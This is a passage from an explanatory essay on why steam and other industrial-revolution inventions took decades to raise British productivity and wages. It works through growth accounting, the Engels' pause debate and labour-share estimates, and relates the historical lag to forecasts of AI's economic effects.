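# The lag between new technologies and economic growth: the British industrial revolution, its frictions, and forecasts for AI

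## What does it mean for a technology to arrive before growth does?

The industrial revolution was the change from hand work in homes and small workshops to powered machinery in factories. It began in Britain in the second half of the eighteenth century, and its best-known machine is the steam engine. James Watt, a Scottish instrument maker, patented a much improved version in 1769. Steam had its largest effect on British productivity in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, more than eighty years after Watt's patent.

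Economists call the time between a new technology and its effects a lag. In *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2021) found lags after steam, electricity and computers, and the lags for steam and electricity were long. Crafts made the comparison with artificial intelligence (AI) in mind. If great inventions usually take decades to show up in national income, a forecast of AI's effect on growth should perhaps allow for decades too, depending on what caused the earlier lags.

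A figure for a lag is hard to interpret without knowing which events mark its start and end. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, gives the lag after Watt's engine as about 80 years in one passage and about a hundred in another. The article dates steam's peak effect to 1850–70, so the two figures probably differ only in whether they count to 1850 or 1870. The lag is about 60 years if it ends with the first visible gains, which Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, puts after 1830. If it starts with Thomas Newcomen's cruder steam engine of 1712, which mine owners bought and used, the lag to 1850 is 138 years. The same problem affects comparisons between technologies. Crafts compares steam's 80 years with 40 for electricity, but counts electricity's lag from the first commercial power stations and steam's from a patent.

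### Britain in 1760

In 1760 all the water wheels, windmills and steam engines in Britain supplied about 85,000 horsepower, roughly what 600 modern family cars can produce. Water supplied 70,000 of that and steam 5,000, mostly from engines that pumped out mines. People and animals did all other work. Women spun yarn at home, one thread at a time, weavers worked hand looms, and ironmasters needed charcoal to make wrought iron. A series of inventions followed over the next 25 years. In about 1764 James Hargreaves built the spinning jenny, a hand-turned frame on which one person could spin several threads at once. Richard Arkwright's water frame, patented in 1769, drew out cotton between rollers and ran on a water wheel. James Watt's engine, patented the same year, condensed its steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder stayed hot, and it burned less than half as much coal as the older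 Newcomen engine for the same work. In 1781 Watt patented a way to make the engine turn a wheel, so it could drive machinery as well as pumps. Samuel Crompton's mule (1779) combined features of the jenny and the water frame and made yarn that was both fine and strong. Henry Cort's puddling process (1784) produced wrought iron with coal instead of charcoal, and Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785.

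New technology soon transformed Britain's cotton and iron industries, but productivity in the country as a whole grew slowly. *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2002) presents reconciling these two facts as the puzzle.

### From invention to use, to productivity, to wages

"Lag" covers three different waits, which can have different causes. People may take years to adopt an invention widely, productivity may take years to rise visibly after that, and wages may take years to follow productivity. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) draws a similar lesson from the industrial revolution, treating technical capability, commercial scale and labour market adjustment as distinct stages.

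Steam took about 60 years to go from invention to wide adoption, if "wide" means supplying as much power as water. In 1830 each supplied about 165,000 horsepower, according to the figures in Crafts. This is a generous definition, because even in 1870 mining and cotton textiles used nearly half of all steam power, and farming used almost none.

Another 20 to 40 years passed between 1830 and the peak of steam's effect on productivity. This is partly because a firm switches to a new machine at about the point where the machine becomes slightly cheaper than the old method, so the first firms to switch save very little. The large savings come later, as the machine improves. Firms also have to rearrange their work to get the full benefit. They moved workers into factories to use steam, as Kishtainy notes, and rebuilt production lines to use electricity.

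The lag before wages rise is harder to date, and Watt's patent alone can't date it, because wages depend on the productivity of the whole economy and on how owners and workers divide the gains. The spinning jenny made yarn cheap, which raised the demand for weavers and hence their pay, but the power loom later ruined the hand weavers. The economic historian Robert Allen found that British output per worker rose in the early nineteenth century while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) barely changed until about 1850. He called this period Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of Manchester's workers. According to the University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021), Crafts instead held that wages grew slowly because productivity did, which would leave little productivity growth for wages to lag behind.

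Some inventions don't have to go through all this. A better bread oven, to take Kishtainy's example, makes only bakers more effective. Steam was a general-purpose technology, meaning one that has many uses across the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. The standard source for the idea, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992), lists pervasiveness, meaning that many industries use the technology as an input; room for technical improvement; and "innovational complementarities", meaning that an advance in the technology makes research in the industries that use it more productive. Crafts uses a definition by the economist Richard Lipsey and colleagues, in which the technology starts with plenty of room to improve and only "eventually" spreads widely, so some lag is nearly guaranteed. The definition also works best in hindsight,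 since nobody in 1769 could have known that Watt's pump would become a general-purpose technology.

### Growth accounting

To say when a technology affected growth, economists need a way to divide growth among its causes. They usually start from labour productivity, which is output per worker or per hour worked. The choice between the two matters because a weaver who works two more hours a day makes more cloth, but no more per hour. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) defines labour productivity by the hour in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, but historians often have only a count of workers.

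Output per worker can rise because each worker has more equipment, buildings and other capital to work with. Economists call this capital deepening. It can also rise because the same labour and capital yield more than before, and that part is growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Growth accounting is the method of splitting growth into these pieces. In words:

*growth of output per worker = capital's share of income × growth of capital per worker + growth of TFP*

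In symbols, as Crafts and Woltjer (2021), in *Growth accounting in economic history*, write it:

$$\Delta \ln(Y/L) = \alpha\,\Delta \ln(K/L) + \Delta \ln A$$

Here $Y$ is output, $L$ is labour, $K$ is capital and $A$ is the level of TFP. $\Delta \ln$ means the change in the logarithm, which for small changes is very nearly the growth rate. The weight $\alpha$ is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1 percent and nothing else changes. Economists can't observe $\alpha$ directly, so they assume that markets are competitive and that capital earns what it adds to output. On that assumption $\alpha$ equals the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, usually between 0.25 and 0.40. The equation comes from dividing both sides of the production function $Y = AK^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$ by $L$ and taking logarithms. For Britain before 1860 land was too important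 to leave out, and Crafts and Woltjer's table for the period gives capital a weight of 0.35, labour 0.50 and land 0.15.

Suppose output per worker grows 2 percent a year, capital per worker grows 3 percent, and $\alpha$ is one third. Capital deepening then accounts for one percentage point of growth, and TFP accounts for the other.

TFP growth in that example is calculated as whatever remains after the subtraction. It therefore includes the effects of better machines, but also of better management, larger and more efficient plants, the movement of workers from poor farms to busier trades, and any errors in the data. If a historian overstates output growth by half a percentage point, TFP growth comes out half a point too high. When later scholars lowered the early estimates of British output growth, the estimates of TFP growth fell too.

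The equation also draws too clean a line between capital and technology. A steam engine is a new technology and a piece of capital at once, and nobody can use the idea without buying the object. When Crafts estimates what steam contributed to labour productivity, the sum therefore has two terms:

$$s_S\,\Delta \ln(K_S/L) + \gamma\,\Delta \ln A_S$$

The first term is the growth of steam capital per worker, weighted by steam capital's share of national income ($s_S$). The second is TFP growth in supplying steam power, weighted by the size of that activity in the economy ($\gamma$). Crafts infers this TFP growth from the falling real cost of a horsepower. Robert Fogel, who studied American railways in the 1960s, would have counted only the second term, because he argued that without railways investors would have put the same money into something else and earned a normal return. The true contribution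 probably lies between the two estimates, since a country can hardly find equally good uses for so much money. For steam, the choice of method changes none of Crafts's main conclusions. Neither method captures spillovers, the gains that other industries make because cheap power lets them work in new ways.

### The arithmetic of a small sector

The weights in these equations explain a good part of the puzzle before anyone mentions bad engines or stubborn mill owners. Imagine an industry that produces 2 percent of national output, and let its productivity grow 10 percent a year, which is spectacular. Its contribution to national growth is

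$$0.02 \times 10\% = 0.2 \text{ percentage points a year.}$$

If productivity in the rest of the economy grows 1 percent a year, national productivity growth is 1.18 percent. Nobody could distinguish that from 1 percent using eighteenth-century statistics.

The industry adds more to national growth as its share of the economy rises, and that takes time. If its sales grow 5 percent a year faster than the rest of the economy's, its share is still just under 4 percent after 14 years and reaches 10 percent only after about 35, when it adds one percentage point a year to national growth. The industry is equally inventive throughout, so the lag comes from its size alone.

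The industry's share of the economy may also fail to grow. That share depends on the value of its sales, and an industry whose productivity rises 10 percent a year will tend to cut its prices by about as much. If customers respond by buying only 10 percent more, its revenue stays roughly flat and its share of a growing economy shrinks. Its contribution to growth then never exceeds 0.2 percentage points, even if its machines keep improving.

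Real British industries were less extreme. Crafts and Woltjer report estimates for 1780 to 1860 in which the modernised sectors made up 29 percent of the economy and had TFP growth of 1.2 percent a year, against 0.3 percent elsewhere. That gives about 0.5 percent for the whole country, with nearly two thirds of it from the modernised sectors. TFP grew fastest in cotton textiles, at 1.9 percent a year, and the industry accounted for about a quarter of all TFP growth. Trades such as domestic service, which employed many people, hardly changed.

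In such sums, the correct weight for an industry's TFP growth is its total sales divided by national income, a ratio called the Domar weight after Evsey Domar. This is larger than the industry's share of national income because cheaper yarn, for example, also lowers costs for the weavers who buy it. Across all industries, the weights add up to more than one.

### Technological causes and frictions

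A new industry adds little to total output at first because it is small. Why firms were slow to adopt its machines needs a separate explanation, which may be a technological cause or a friction. A technological cause is a fault in the machine itself, which works badly or costs too much for what it does. A friction is an obstacle to using a technology that already works and would be profitable, such as scarce credit, money already invested in older equipment, opposition or law.

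Suppose a mill owner near Manchester in 1830 is considering a 20-horsepower steam engine, which would cost about £1,200 at Crafts's figure of about £60 per horsepower. If the owner has a good river and the water wheel is cheaper to run, the mill stays with water for a technological reason. If the engine would easily cover its cost but no bank will lend the £1,200, the mill stays with water because of a friction. The number of steam engines would be the same in both cases, so only evidence on costs can distinguish them.

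Sometimes that evidence shows that people who were slow to adopt a technology were not backward. Early in the nineteenth century, Cornish mine owners adopted high-pressure engines that saved a lot of coal, but the Lancashire cotton mills did not. Coal was expensive in Cornwall and cheap in Lancashire, where mills also needed steadier power and would have had to spend more on equipment. High-pressure engines became worth buying there only after a better boiler was invented in the early 1840s. Whether a machine is too expensive depends on the cost of what it replaces. *What if they gave an industrial revolution and nobody came*, a review of a book by Allen, sets out the broader argument that Britain's high wages and cheap energy made machines that saved labour and burned coal profitable there when they would have lost money elsewhere.

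Some causes of delay are hard to classify as either technological or frictions. The University of Sussex article lists Crafts's reasons for the lag as gradual improvement of the technology, slowly falling prices of equipment, and the time firms need to invest in reorganising themselves. The first two are plainly technological, but reorganisation could be either. If the cost of rebuilding the mill is added to the price of the engine, the engine does not pay yet and the delay is technological. If that cost is left out, the rebuilding looks like a friction. Either treatment is defensible as long as the cost is counted only once. Other writers use "friction" much more loosely. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, attributes the gradual pace of past transformations to "various frictions and barriers to impact", which could include nearly everything that slows a technology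 down.

The narrower meaning is the useful one for prediction. When the cause of the lag is technological, a forecaster can track the falling cost of the new method and expect firms to switch once it matches the cost of the old one, starting where the old method is most expensive. Faster improvement shortens the lag. When the cause is a friction, a better machine may help very little. The lag ends when a law changes, lenders become more willing to lend, the old equipment wears out, or a new firm with no old equipment enters the trade, and governments can sometimes make this happen sooner.

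Crafts attributed steam's delay mainly to technology, because science was primitive and engineers needed decades to understand what steam could do. If he is right, steam's 80-year lag is a poor guide to AI or any other technology that improves quickly. It is a better guide if credit, sunk costs and law caused more of the delay, because a fast-improving technology can run into the same obstacles.

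## How slowly did British output and wages rise after the great inventions?

Economic historians now estimate that British output per worker grew about 0.3 percent a year between 1800 and 1830. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole had estimated 1.3 percent in *British Economic Growth, 1688–1959* (1962). Their figure made the lag between the great inventions and faster growth look short, because productivity seemed to have surged about thirty years after Arkwright's and Watt's patents.

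Much of the revision came from a change in how they added up industries. Good records survive for cotton and iron, but only poor ones for many other trades. In his 1955 index of British industry, the economist Walther Hoffmann had assumed that trades without records grew at the average rate of the trades with them. This doubled cotton's effective weight in the index, from 6 percent to 12, even though cotton output grew by 2,200 percent between 1770 and 1815 while most other trades grew by 40 to 200 percent. If everything else grew by 100 percent, doubling cotton's weight raises the calculated growth of industry as a whole from 226 percent to 352.

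The economic historian Knick Harley made this criticism in 1982 and argued that Deane and Cole had given too much weight to overseas trade. Crafts, working separately, found that Deane and Cole had also used an unsuitable price index. In joint work published in 1992, Crafts and Harley estimated that output per worker grew by only 0.38 percent a year between 1780 and 1830.

If growth before a given date was slower, the country must have started out richer. With output per worker at 100 in 1830, the figure for 1800 would have been 68 if growth was 1.3 percent a year and 91 if it was 0.31 percent. Harley (2019) writes in *The Industrial Revolution in General Equilibrium* that economic historians now generally accept that Britain was already fairly prosperous by 1750, and cites an estimate that output per head had grown by about 60 percent in the previous hundred years.

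### Did the ordinary trades improve?

By the 1990s the dispute had moved to the less famous industries. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey had earlier estimated that national productivity grew 1.19 percent a year between 1780 and 1860, while Harley estimated 0.55 percent. Textiles, iron, canals, railways and shipping together contributed 0.52 percentage points in McCloskey's estimate and 0.34 in Harley's. Most of the gap came from the rest of the economy outside farming, which contributed 0.55 points in McCloskey's estimate and 0.02 in Harley's.

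Direct records for these trades are scarce, so Temin (1997), in *Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution*, looked for evidence in foreign trade. Temin used a model that goes back to the economist David Ricardo, in which a country makes whatever it can make more cheaply than foreigners, given the wages in both places. Suppose a British hatter needs 10 hours to make a hat, a foreign hatter needs 12, and British wages are 1.1 times foreign wages. Measured in hours of foreign wages, the British hat costs 11 and the foreign one 12, so Britain exports hats. If British cotton mills then become many times more productive while hat-making stays the same, foreigners buy more British cloth, the mills compete for workers, and British wages rise to, say, 1.3 times foreign wages. The British hat now costs 13, so Britain imports hats.

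In the middle of the nineteenth century, Britain exported £4.7 million worth of linens a year, along with beer, glass, soap, books, candles, hats and parasols. It imported almost no manufactured goods apart from silks, clocks and watches, and a few cotton and woollen articles. If progress had been confined to cotton and iron, Britain's exports should have narrowed to those goods. Temin concluded that a wide range of industries must have become more productive.

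Harley and Crafts (2000), in *Simulating the Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution*, replied that the model was too simple because labour is its only input, which leaves out the scarcity of farmland. They built a computable general equilibrium model, a computer simulation that finds the prices and wages at which supply matches demand in every market at once. In the simulation, a growing population presses on limited farmland and Britain has to import food. Cotton exports can't pay for all of it, because foreigners will buy much more cloth only at much lower prices, so Britain keeps exporting other goods such as hats and soap. The simulation assumes no technical progress in this group of trades, yet their exports grow 2.3-fold between 1770 and 1841, compared with an actual increase of about 2.1-fold.

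The simulation is less accurate elsewhere. Its exports of metal goods grow 31-fold, when the real increase was 4.5-fold, and its food imports grow about twice as much as they really did. It is enough to show that exporting a wide range of goods does not prove widespread progress, but it is weak evidence that hat-making made no progress. In a lecture to the British Academy, Allen (2010) left the question open for 1801 to 1831 but thought it clear that many ordinary industries had become more productive between 1500 and 1850.

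### Output and productivity from 1770 to 1860

Temin's test concerned how widely productivity rose and couldn't measure how fast. For that, historians now mostly rely on estimates of British output from 1270 to 1870 that Stephen Broadberry and four co-authors published in 2015. The new estimates hardly changed the overall pace, with output per worker rising by 38.4 percent between 1780 and 1840, against 39.0 percent on the older Crafts and Harley basis. They did add annual detail, including a GDP deflator, a price index for everything the country produced.

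Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, used these figures to restate the record from 1770, the year after Watt's and Arkwright's patents. Output per worker, set at 100 in 1770, was 115.9 in 1820, 143.9 in 1840 and 164.1 in 1860. It rose by less than a sixth in the first fifty years, despite the water frame, the mule, puddled iron and Watt's engine. Growth slowed from 0.43 percent a year in 1770–1800 to 0.31 percent in 1800–30, then tripled to 0.92 percent in 1830–60.

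TFP followed a similar course. Between 1770 and 1800 total output grew by 1.2 percent a year, labour by 0.9, capital by 1.2 and land by 0.5. Crafts gave labour a weight of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each, so TFP growth was:

$$1.2 - (0.6 \times 0.9) - (0.2 \times 1.2) - (0.2 \times 0.5) = 0.32 \text{ percent a year}$$

Crafts checked the result with a second method, which uses the prices of inputs instead of their quantities. If an economy gets more output from the same inputs, somebody receives the extra as wages, profits or rent. TFP growth should therefore equal the average growth of real wages, the profit rate and real land rents, weighted by the shares of labour, capital and land in national income.

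| Period | TFP growth from quantities (% a year) | TFP growth from wages, profits and rents (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1770–1800 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| 1830–1860 | 0.64 | 0.83 |

With perfect data the two columns would match, so the difference between them gives some idea of how rough the data are. Both stay below 1 percent throughout. The second method also makes it unlikely that historians have overlooked a surge in TFP. It gives wages 60 percent of the weight, so a surge without fast-growing wages would have required enormous gains in profits or rents.

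The distribution of jobs helps explain the slow growth. Textiles, metals and machine-making, the industries most people associate with the industrial revolution, employed 13.4 percent of workers in 1851, more than eighty years after the water frame. They made up less than a third of industrial employment. New technology had barely touched farming or most services other than transport. If employment is a fair guide to the three industries' weight in the economy, productivity growth of 3 percent a year in all of them would have added only 0.4 points to national growth. Crafts also attributes the slow growth to the gradual improvement of the machines. Steam, the best-known case, added only about 0.02 points a year to labour productivity growth between 1800 and 1830.

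### Growth that began in 1600

Every estimate so far starts from output, for which records are sparse before 1700. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) instead starts from wages and population, which are among the best-recorded figures for England and go back to 1250.

When the amount of land is fixed, each extra worker adds less than the one before, so wages fall as the population grows and rise as it shrinks. Thomas Malthus built his theory of population on this point at the end of the eighteenth century. It fits medieval England well. The Black Death of 1348 and later plagues roughly halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose steeply. The population then recovered, and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, which suggests that productivity had not changed. During the seventeenth century, wages became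 higher than they had been in earlier centuries at the same population, because workers had become more productive.

Bouscasse and colleagues turned this into an equation:

$$w_t = \phi + a_t - \alpha\, l_t$$

Here $w$ is the logarithm of the real wage, $l$ the logarithm of the number of workers, $a$ the logarithm of productivity and $\phi$ a constant. The coefficient $\alpha$ measures how strongly wages fall when the workforce grows. To estimate it, they treated the Black Death as a natural experiment and divided the change in wages between the 1340s and the 1360s by the change in population, which gave 0.70. At that value, doubling the workforce cuts wages by 38 percent if productivity stays the same. If wages stay the same instead, productivity must have risen by 62 percent. Applying the equation to each decade gives a history of productivity.

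Their main model, which adds capital and lets the population respond to wages, puts productivity growth at zero before 1600, about 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860. The last two rates, roughly 0.2 and 0.5 percent a year, are a little lower than Crafts's TFP estimates. The dates are less certain than the growth rates. The most likely date for the first change is 1600, but a simpler version of the model gives only a 60 percent chance that it came before 1640. They chose the second date, 1810, themselves to mark the industrial revolution.

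The 5 percent estimate also depends on an assumption about land. If land mattered as much in 1860 as it did in the Middle Ages, the same model gives productivity growth of 16 percent a decade in the early nineteenth century, three times as fast. Bouscasse and colleagues let land's importance fall after 1760 and use records of rents and capital to estimate how far. Because rents rose only modestly while population and capital grew rapidly, they conclude that land's weight in production fell from 0.54 to 0.29. They attribute this fall to coal. England's energy had once come mainly from people, animals and firewood, all of which need land. Energy use in England and Wales grew eightfold between 1750 and 1850, and coal supplied nearly all the increase.

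An economist could reasonably count this escape from the land as technological progress, which would make progress after 1800 much faster than 5 percent a decade. Output per worker would have grown no faster, though, because most of that progress would have gone into supporting a larger population on the same land. The earlier start of productivity growth matters more for the lag. If productivity was already rising a century and a half before Watt, the great inventions can explain only the acceleration, from about 0.2 to 0.5 percent a year by this estimate.

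### What happened to wages

Whether workers received their share of this growth is a separate dispute. According to Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by 12 percent. Over the following sixty years output per worker rose by 90 percent and wages by 123 percent. Crafts reworked the first comparison from the same sources and got 39 percent for output, and Allen's own revised cost-of-living index gives 18 percent for wages. The gap remained, but it had shrunk by more than a third. With Broadberry's output figures and Allen's wage series, the record looks like this:

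| Year | Earnings, adjusted for the cost of living | Earnings, adjusted for the price of British output | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1800 | 109.3 | 104.2 | 113.8 |
| 1820 | 111.6 | 112.2 | 115.9 |
| 1830 | 114.3 | 124.3 | 124.7 |
| 1840 | 127.1 | 139.8 | 143.9 |
| 1850 | 148.9 | 165.3 | 154.3 |
| 1860 | 154.7 | 167.1 | 164.1 |

Output and living standards both rose slowly up to 1820, and the difference between them was small. Earnings fell clearly behind output in the 1820s and 1830s but had nearly caught up by 1850.

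The two earnings columns start from the same money wages and differ only in the price index. The cost-of-living index tracks the prices of what workers bought, while the GDP deflator tracks the prices of what Britain produced, including large amounts of cotton cloth for export. The relative price of a standard piece of printing calico fell by about four fifths between the early 1780s and the late 1820s. Suppose a mill pays a spinner 10 shillings a week while cloth falls from 2 shillings a yard to 1 and bread stays the same price. The spinner can buy no more bread, but the mill has to sell ten yards of cloth to pay the wage instead of five. Foreign customers got much of the benefit of cheap cloth. Between 1801 and 1840 the price of British exports relative to imports fell by more than 40 percent.

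The cost-of-living index is the right one for judging how well workers lived, but the wrong one for working out how national income was divided. The labour share is total money wages divided by money GDP:

$$\text{labour share} = \frac{wL}{pY} = \frac{w/p}{Y/L}$$

Here $w$ is the money wage, $L$ the number of workers, $Y$ real output and $p$ the price of output. The same $p$ has to appear with wages and with output, or it doesn't cancel. Allen had no annual GDP deflator in 2009 and used the cost of living for wages. Crafts used the deflator for both. Starting from Allen's labour share of 55.8 percent in 1800, the calculation for 1840 is:

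$$55.8 \times \frac{139.8/104.2}{143.9/113.8} = 59.2$$

With the cost-of-living column, the same calculation gives 51.3, and Allen's own figure for 1840 is 49.0, so the price index explains most of the difference in that year. It explains less than half by 1860, when Allen puts the labour share at 44.4 percent and Crafts puts it at 60.2. (The index numbers in the table give 62.1 for 1860, a small inconsistency in Crafts's paper.) Most of the remaining gap seems to come from the older output figures that Allen used, in which output per worker rose by about 69 percent between 1800 and 1860, compared with 44 percent in Crafts's table.

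Allen had also checked the result in money terms, which needs no price index, using Deane and Cole's figures for money GDP. He found that labour's share fell from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841. The economic historian Gregory Clark thinks Deane and Cole underestimated property income in 1801 because they allowed too little for tax evasion. If Clark is right, labour's share was lower in 1801 than Allen calculated and may not have fallen at all. Allen replied that Clark's evidence came from new leases, whose rents are higher than average when prices are rising.

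The best evidence against a large fall comes from Allen's later work. In 2019 he estimated factor shares from social tables, which are lists, compiled during the period, of the number of families in each class and their incomes.

| Estimate of labour's share (%) | About 1800 | 1840s | 1860s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen, from wages and output | 55.8 | 49.0 | 44.4 |
| Allen, from social tables | 56.6 (1798) | 56.6 (1846) | 55.1 (1867) |
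| Crafts | 55.8 | 59.2 | 60.2 |
| Clark | 57.7 | 64.5 | 65.1 |

Only the first row has a large fall. On Crafts's figures, profits rose from 17.2 percent of national income in 1770 to 31.3 percent in 1860, while the share of land rents fell by almost as much, from 21.8 to 8.5 percent. Mill owners and merchants gained share from landlords, and workers' share ended about where it had started. If there was a pause, it came earlier, between 1770 and 1800, when labour's share fell from 61.0 to 55.8 percent and steam was still too rare to have caused it.

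Other wage series are even more optimistic. Between 1780 and 1840, when output per worker rose by 38 percent, real earnings rose by 46.5 percent according to Clark and by 35 percent according to Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, who used the incomes of workers hired by the year. Crafts saw no good reason to prefer either series. Allen accepted some of Clark's price data, but found that an index combining the best of Clark's data and the older data was much closer to the older, more pessimistic index. He also pointed out that wage growth pauses in Clark's series too, though less severely.

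### Why wages were slow

Allen attributes the pause to a shortage of capital. In the model, new technology made capital more valuable, and machines and buildings could replace workers only to a small extent, so profits rose. Capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, landlords saved less of their rents, and workers saved nothing, so higher profits paid for more investment. By about 1850 there was enough capital to match the technology, and wages then grew along with output. The model reproduces the timing of this turn, which Allen had not built into it. But Allen set the parameters so that labour's share of income fell by ten percentage points between 1770 and 1860. If the share was roughly flat over those years, as Crafts calculates, Allen fitted the model to a fall that didn't happen.

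The evidence for population growth is stronger, because researchers using quite different methods all give it a large role. When Allen reran the model without population growth, wages kept up with output and the pause disappeared. Bouscasse and colleagues get the same result from their theory of scarce land, which doesn't require capitalists to take a larger share. According to Crafts, population growth rose from 0.36 percent a year in 1700–70 to 1.13 percent in 1770–1820, when the old economy could have absorbed a little under 0.5 percent without wages falling. By 1820 Britain had about 35 percent more people than that limit allowed. Before the industrial revolution, an excess that large would have cut real wages by about a quarter, but they rose by 11.6 percent. The inventions may have benefited workers decades before any wage series turned upwards, by preventing a fall.

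Population growth can't fully explain the slow rise in wages either. It was just as fast after 1860, when wages rose strongly, and Allen took this to mean that it held wages down only while capital was scarce. Bouscasse and colleagues would answer that land mattered much less by then. If Allen is right, the lag before wages rise could in principle recur whenever a new technology needs a lot of capital quickly, whereas a lag caused by limited land is specific to an economy that still depended largely on what it could grow.

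### The people who lost

A steady labour share can hide the ruin of particular trades, of which handloom weaving is the best-known case. Cheap yarn drew people into the trade, and the number of weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. Then the power loom spread. By 1830 pay was back to 75 pence, and by 1850 only 43,000 weavers were left. Many of the 240,000 must have entered the trade when it paid well, then seen their pay fall for the rest of their working lives.

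More people lost work in hand-spinning, though they are mostly forgotten. The historian Benjamin Schneider found that machines eliminated the occupation in a little over fifty years, according to the Financial Times article *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?* (2026). Hand-spinning had employed nearly one in six women and children, about 8 percent of the whole population. The new jobs often went to other people. Many of the displaced women found only seasonal farm work, and some found none. Threshing machines similarly reduced farm labourers' winter earnings around 1830. But the lower middle class grew from 8.6 percent of families in 1798 to 15.4 percent in 1846, so the economy was also creating better jobs.

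### How writers on AI use the record

Engels' pause has become a standard warning about AI. In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey compared 46 percent growth in output per worker with 12 percent growth in wages to argue that industrialists took nearly all the early gains. On Crafts's figures, output per worker grew about 1.6 times as much as earnings between 1770 and 1840, whereas Frey's figures give a ratio of 3.8. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argued more broadly in *Power and Progress* (2023) that British workers gained from the new machines only after technology began creating new kinds of work and workers had won more political power. The experience of the handloom weavers fits that argument well, but the national labour share fits it much less well.

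Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, has used the revised figures for the opposite purpose. In *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (December 2025), he argues that bad harvests, war debt and slow productivity growth held wages back, and that there was too little new output for either workers or owners to capture. He is right that growth was small, but he goes too far about the owners, since profits' share of national income almost doubled between 1770 and 1860.

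The Financial Times column objects to both uses because the data are patchy and because Britain then had no universal suffrage, legal trade unions or modern welfare state, so there is little reason to expect wages to behave the same way again. That objection is strongest against detailed predictions about who will gain from AI. It is weaker against predictions of slow output growth, which follows largely from the small size of the new industries, whatever the political institutions. Atkinson's defence of technology is also awkward for AI enthusiasts. If the owners had little to take because the inventions had added so little to output, then even these celebrated technologies did very little for national income in their first sixty years.

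## Why did steam power add so little to growth before 1830?

Steam added an estimated 0.02 percentage points a year to growth in 1800–30, mainly because it was such a small part of the economy. The estimate comes from growth accounting for a single technology, which adds the contributions of capital deepening and the falling cost of power. Crafts estimated both contributions for stationary engines, then for railways and steamships.

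### Counting the engines

Crafts measured steam capital in horsepower, using figures from J. W. Kanefsky's 1979 doctoral thesis. Britain had 5,000 steam horsepower in 1760, 35,000 in 1800, 165,000 in 1830 and 2,060,000 in 1870. Water power grew too, from 120,000 horsepower in 1800 to 230,000 in 1870. Between 1800 and 1830, steam caught up with water, but mill owners still added about a third as much water power as steam power.

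Between 1800 and 1830 steam horsepower grew 5.2 percent a year and the workforce 1.3 percent, so horsepower per worker grew 3.9 percent a year. That is fast, but it has to be multiplied by the share of national income that steam engines earned. At £60 per horsepower, all the engines in Britain in 1830 had cost about £10 million, roughly 1.5 percent of the country's capital. Owners of capital received about a quarter of national income, so the engines' share was about 0.4 percent. The capital deepening term is then:

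$$0.004 \times 3.9 = 0.016 \text{ percentage points a year}$$

Crafts rounds this to 0.02. For 1850–70 the income share was 1.2 percent and horsepower per worker grew 5.2 percent a year:

$$0.012 \times 5.2 = 0.062 \text{ percentage points a year}$$

The contribution roughly quadrupled, mostly because the engines' share of income had tripled. Their growth rate had risen by only a third.

### Pricing the power

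Crafts inferred the second term, TFP growth in steam power, from the cost of a horsepower. If a horsepower becomes cheaper while coal, wages and interest cost the same, engines must be using less of them. The annual costs below include interest, depreciation, coal and labour. They are for a textile mill in a district with cheap coal, such as Manchester, except in the 1760 column, which is for a Newcomen engine at a mine.

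| Cost (£) | 1760 | 1800 | 1830 | 1850 | 1870 | 1910 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installing one horsepower | 42 | 56 | 60 | 37 | 25 | 15 |
| Running one horsepower for a year | 33.5 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 13.4 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

Crafts adjusted these costs for inflation, multiplied the fall in cost over each period by the horsepower in use at the end of it, and expressed the saving as a percentage of national income. Between 1870 and 1910, for example, the real cost per horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0. With 9.659 million horsepower in use, the saving was £37.7 million a year, or 1.84 percent of national income, which adds about 0.05 percentage points a year over the forty years. The method overstates the saving, because many users in 1910 would not have bought so much power at the 1870 price.

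The real cost of a horsepower halved between 1850 and 1870. By 1870 the saving was 1.2 percent of national income, or 0.06 percentage points of growth a year over the twenty years. Capital deepening added another 0.06, so stationary engines contributed 0.12 percentage points a year to growth.

Total factor productivity (TFP) growth in steam power contributed almost nothing to economic growth between 1800 and 1830. The cost of running a horsepower in a Manchester mill was the same at the end of the period as at the start. Since other prices were falling, its real cost rose, and a literal calculation would show TFP in steam power falling 0.6 percent a year. Crafts thought this unlikely and assumed that TFP did not change outside Cornwall, where better engines were saving £84,300 worth of coal a year by the early 1830s. That saving was about 0.02 percent of national income, so it added less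 than 0.001 percentage points a year to growth.

This estimate is a judgement, and in an earlier draft Crafts gave a range for TFP growth over the period of −0.6 to 1.2 percent a year. Using the top of the range would make little difference. Crafts puts the Domar weight of steam engines in 1830 at 1.7 percent, so TFP growth of 1.2 percent a year would add about 0.02 percentage points a year and bring the total to 0.04.

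Watt's engine helped to cut the real cost of steam power by 2.8 percent a year between 1760 and 1800, a faster fall than in 1830–50. But so few people used steam that this added only 0.005 percentage points to annual growth.

### Railways and steamships

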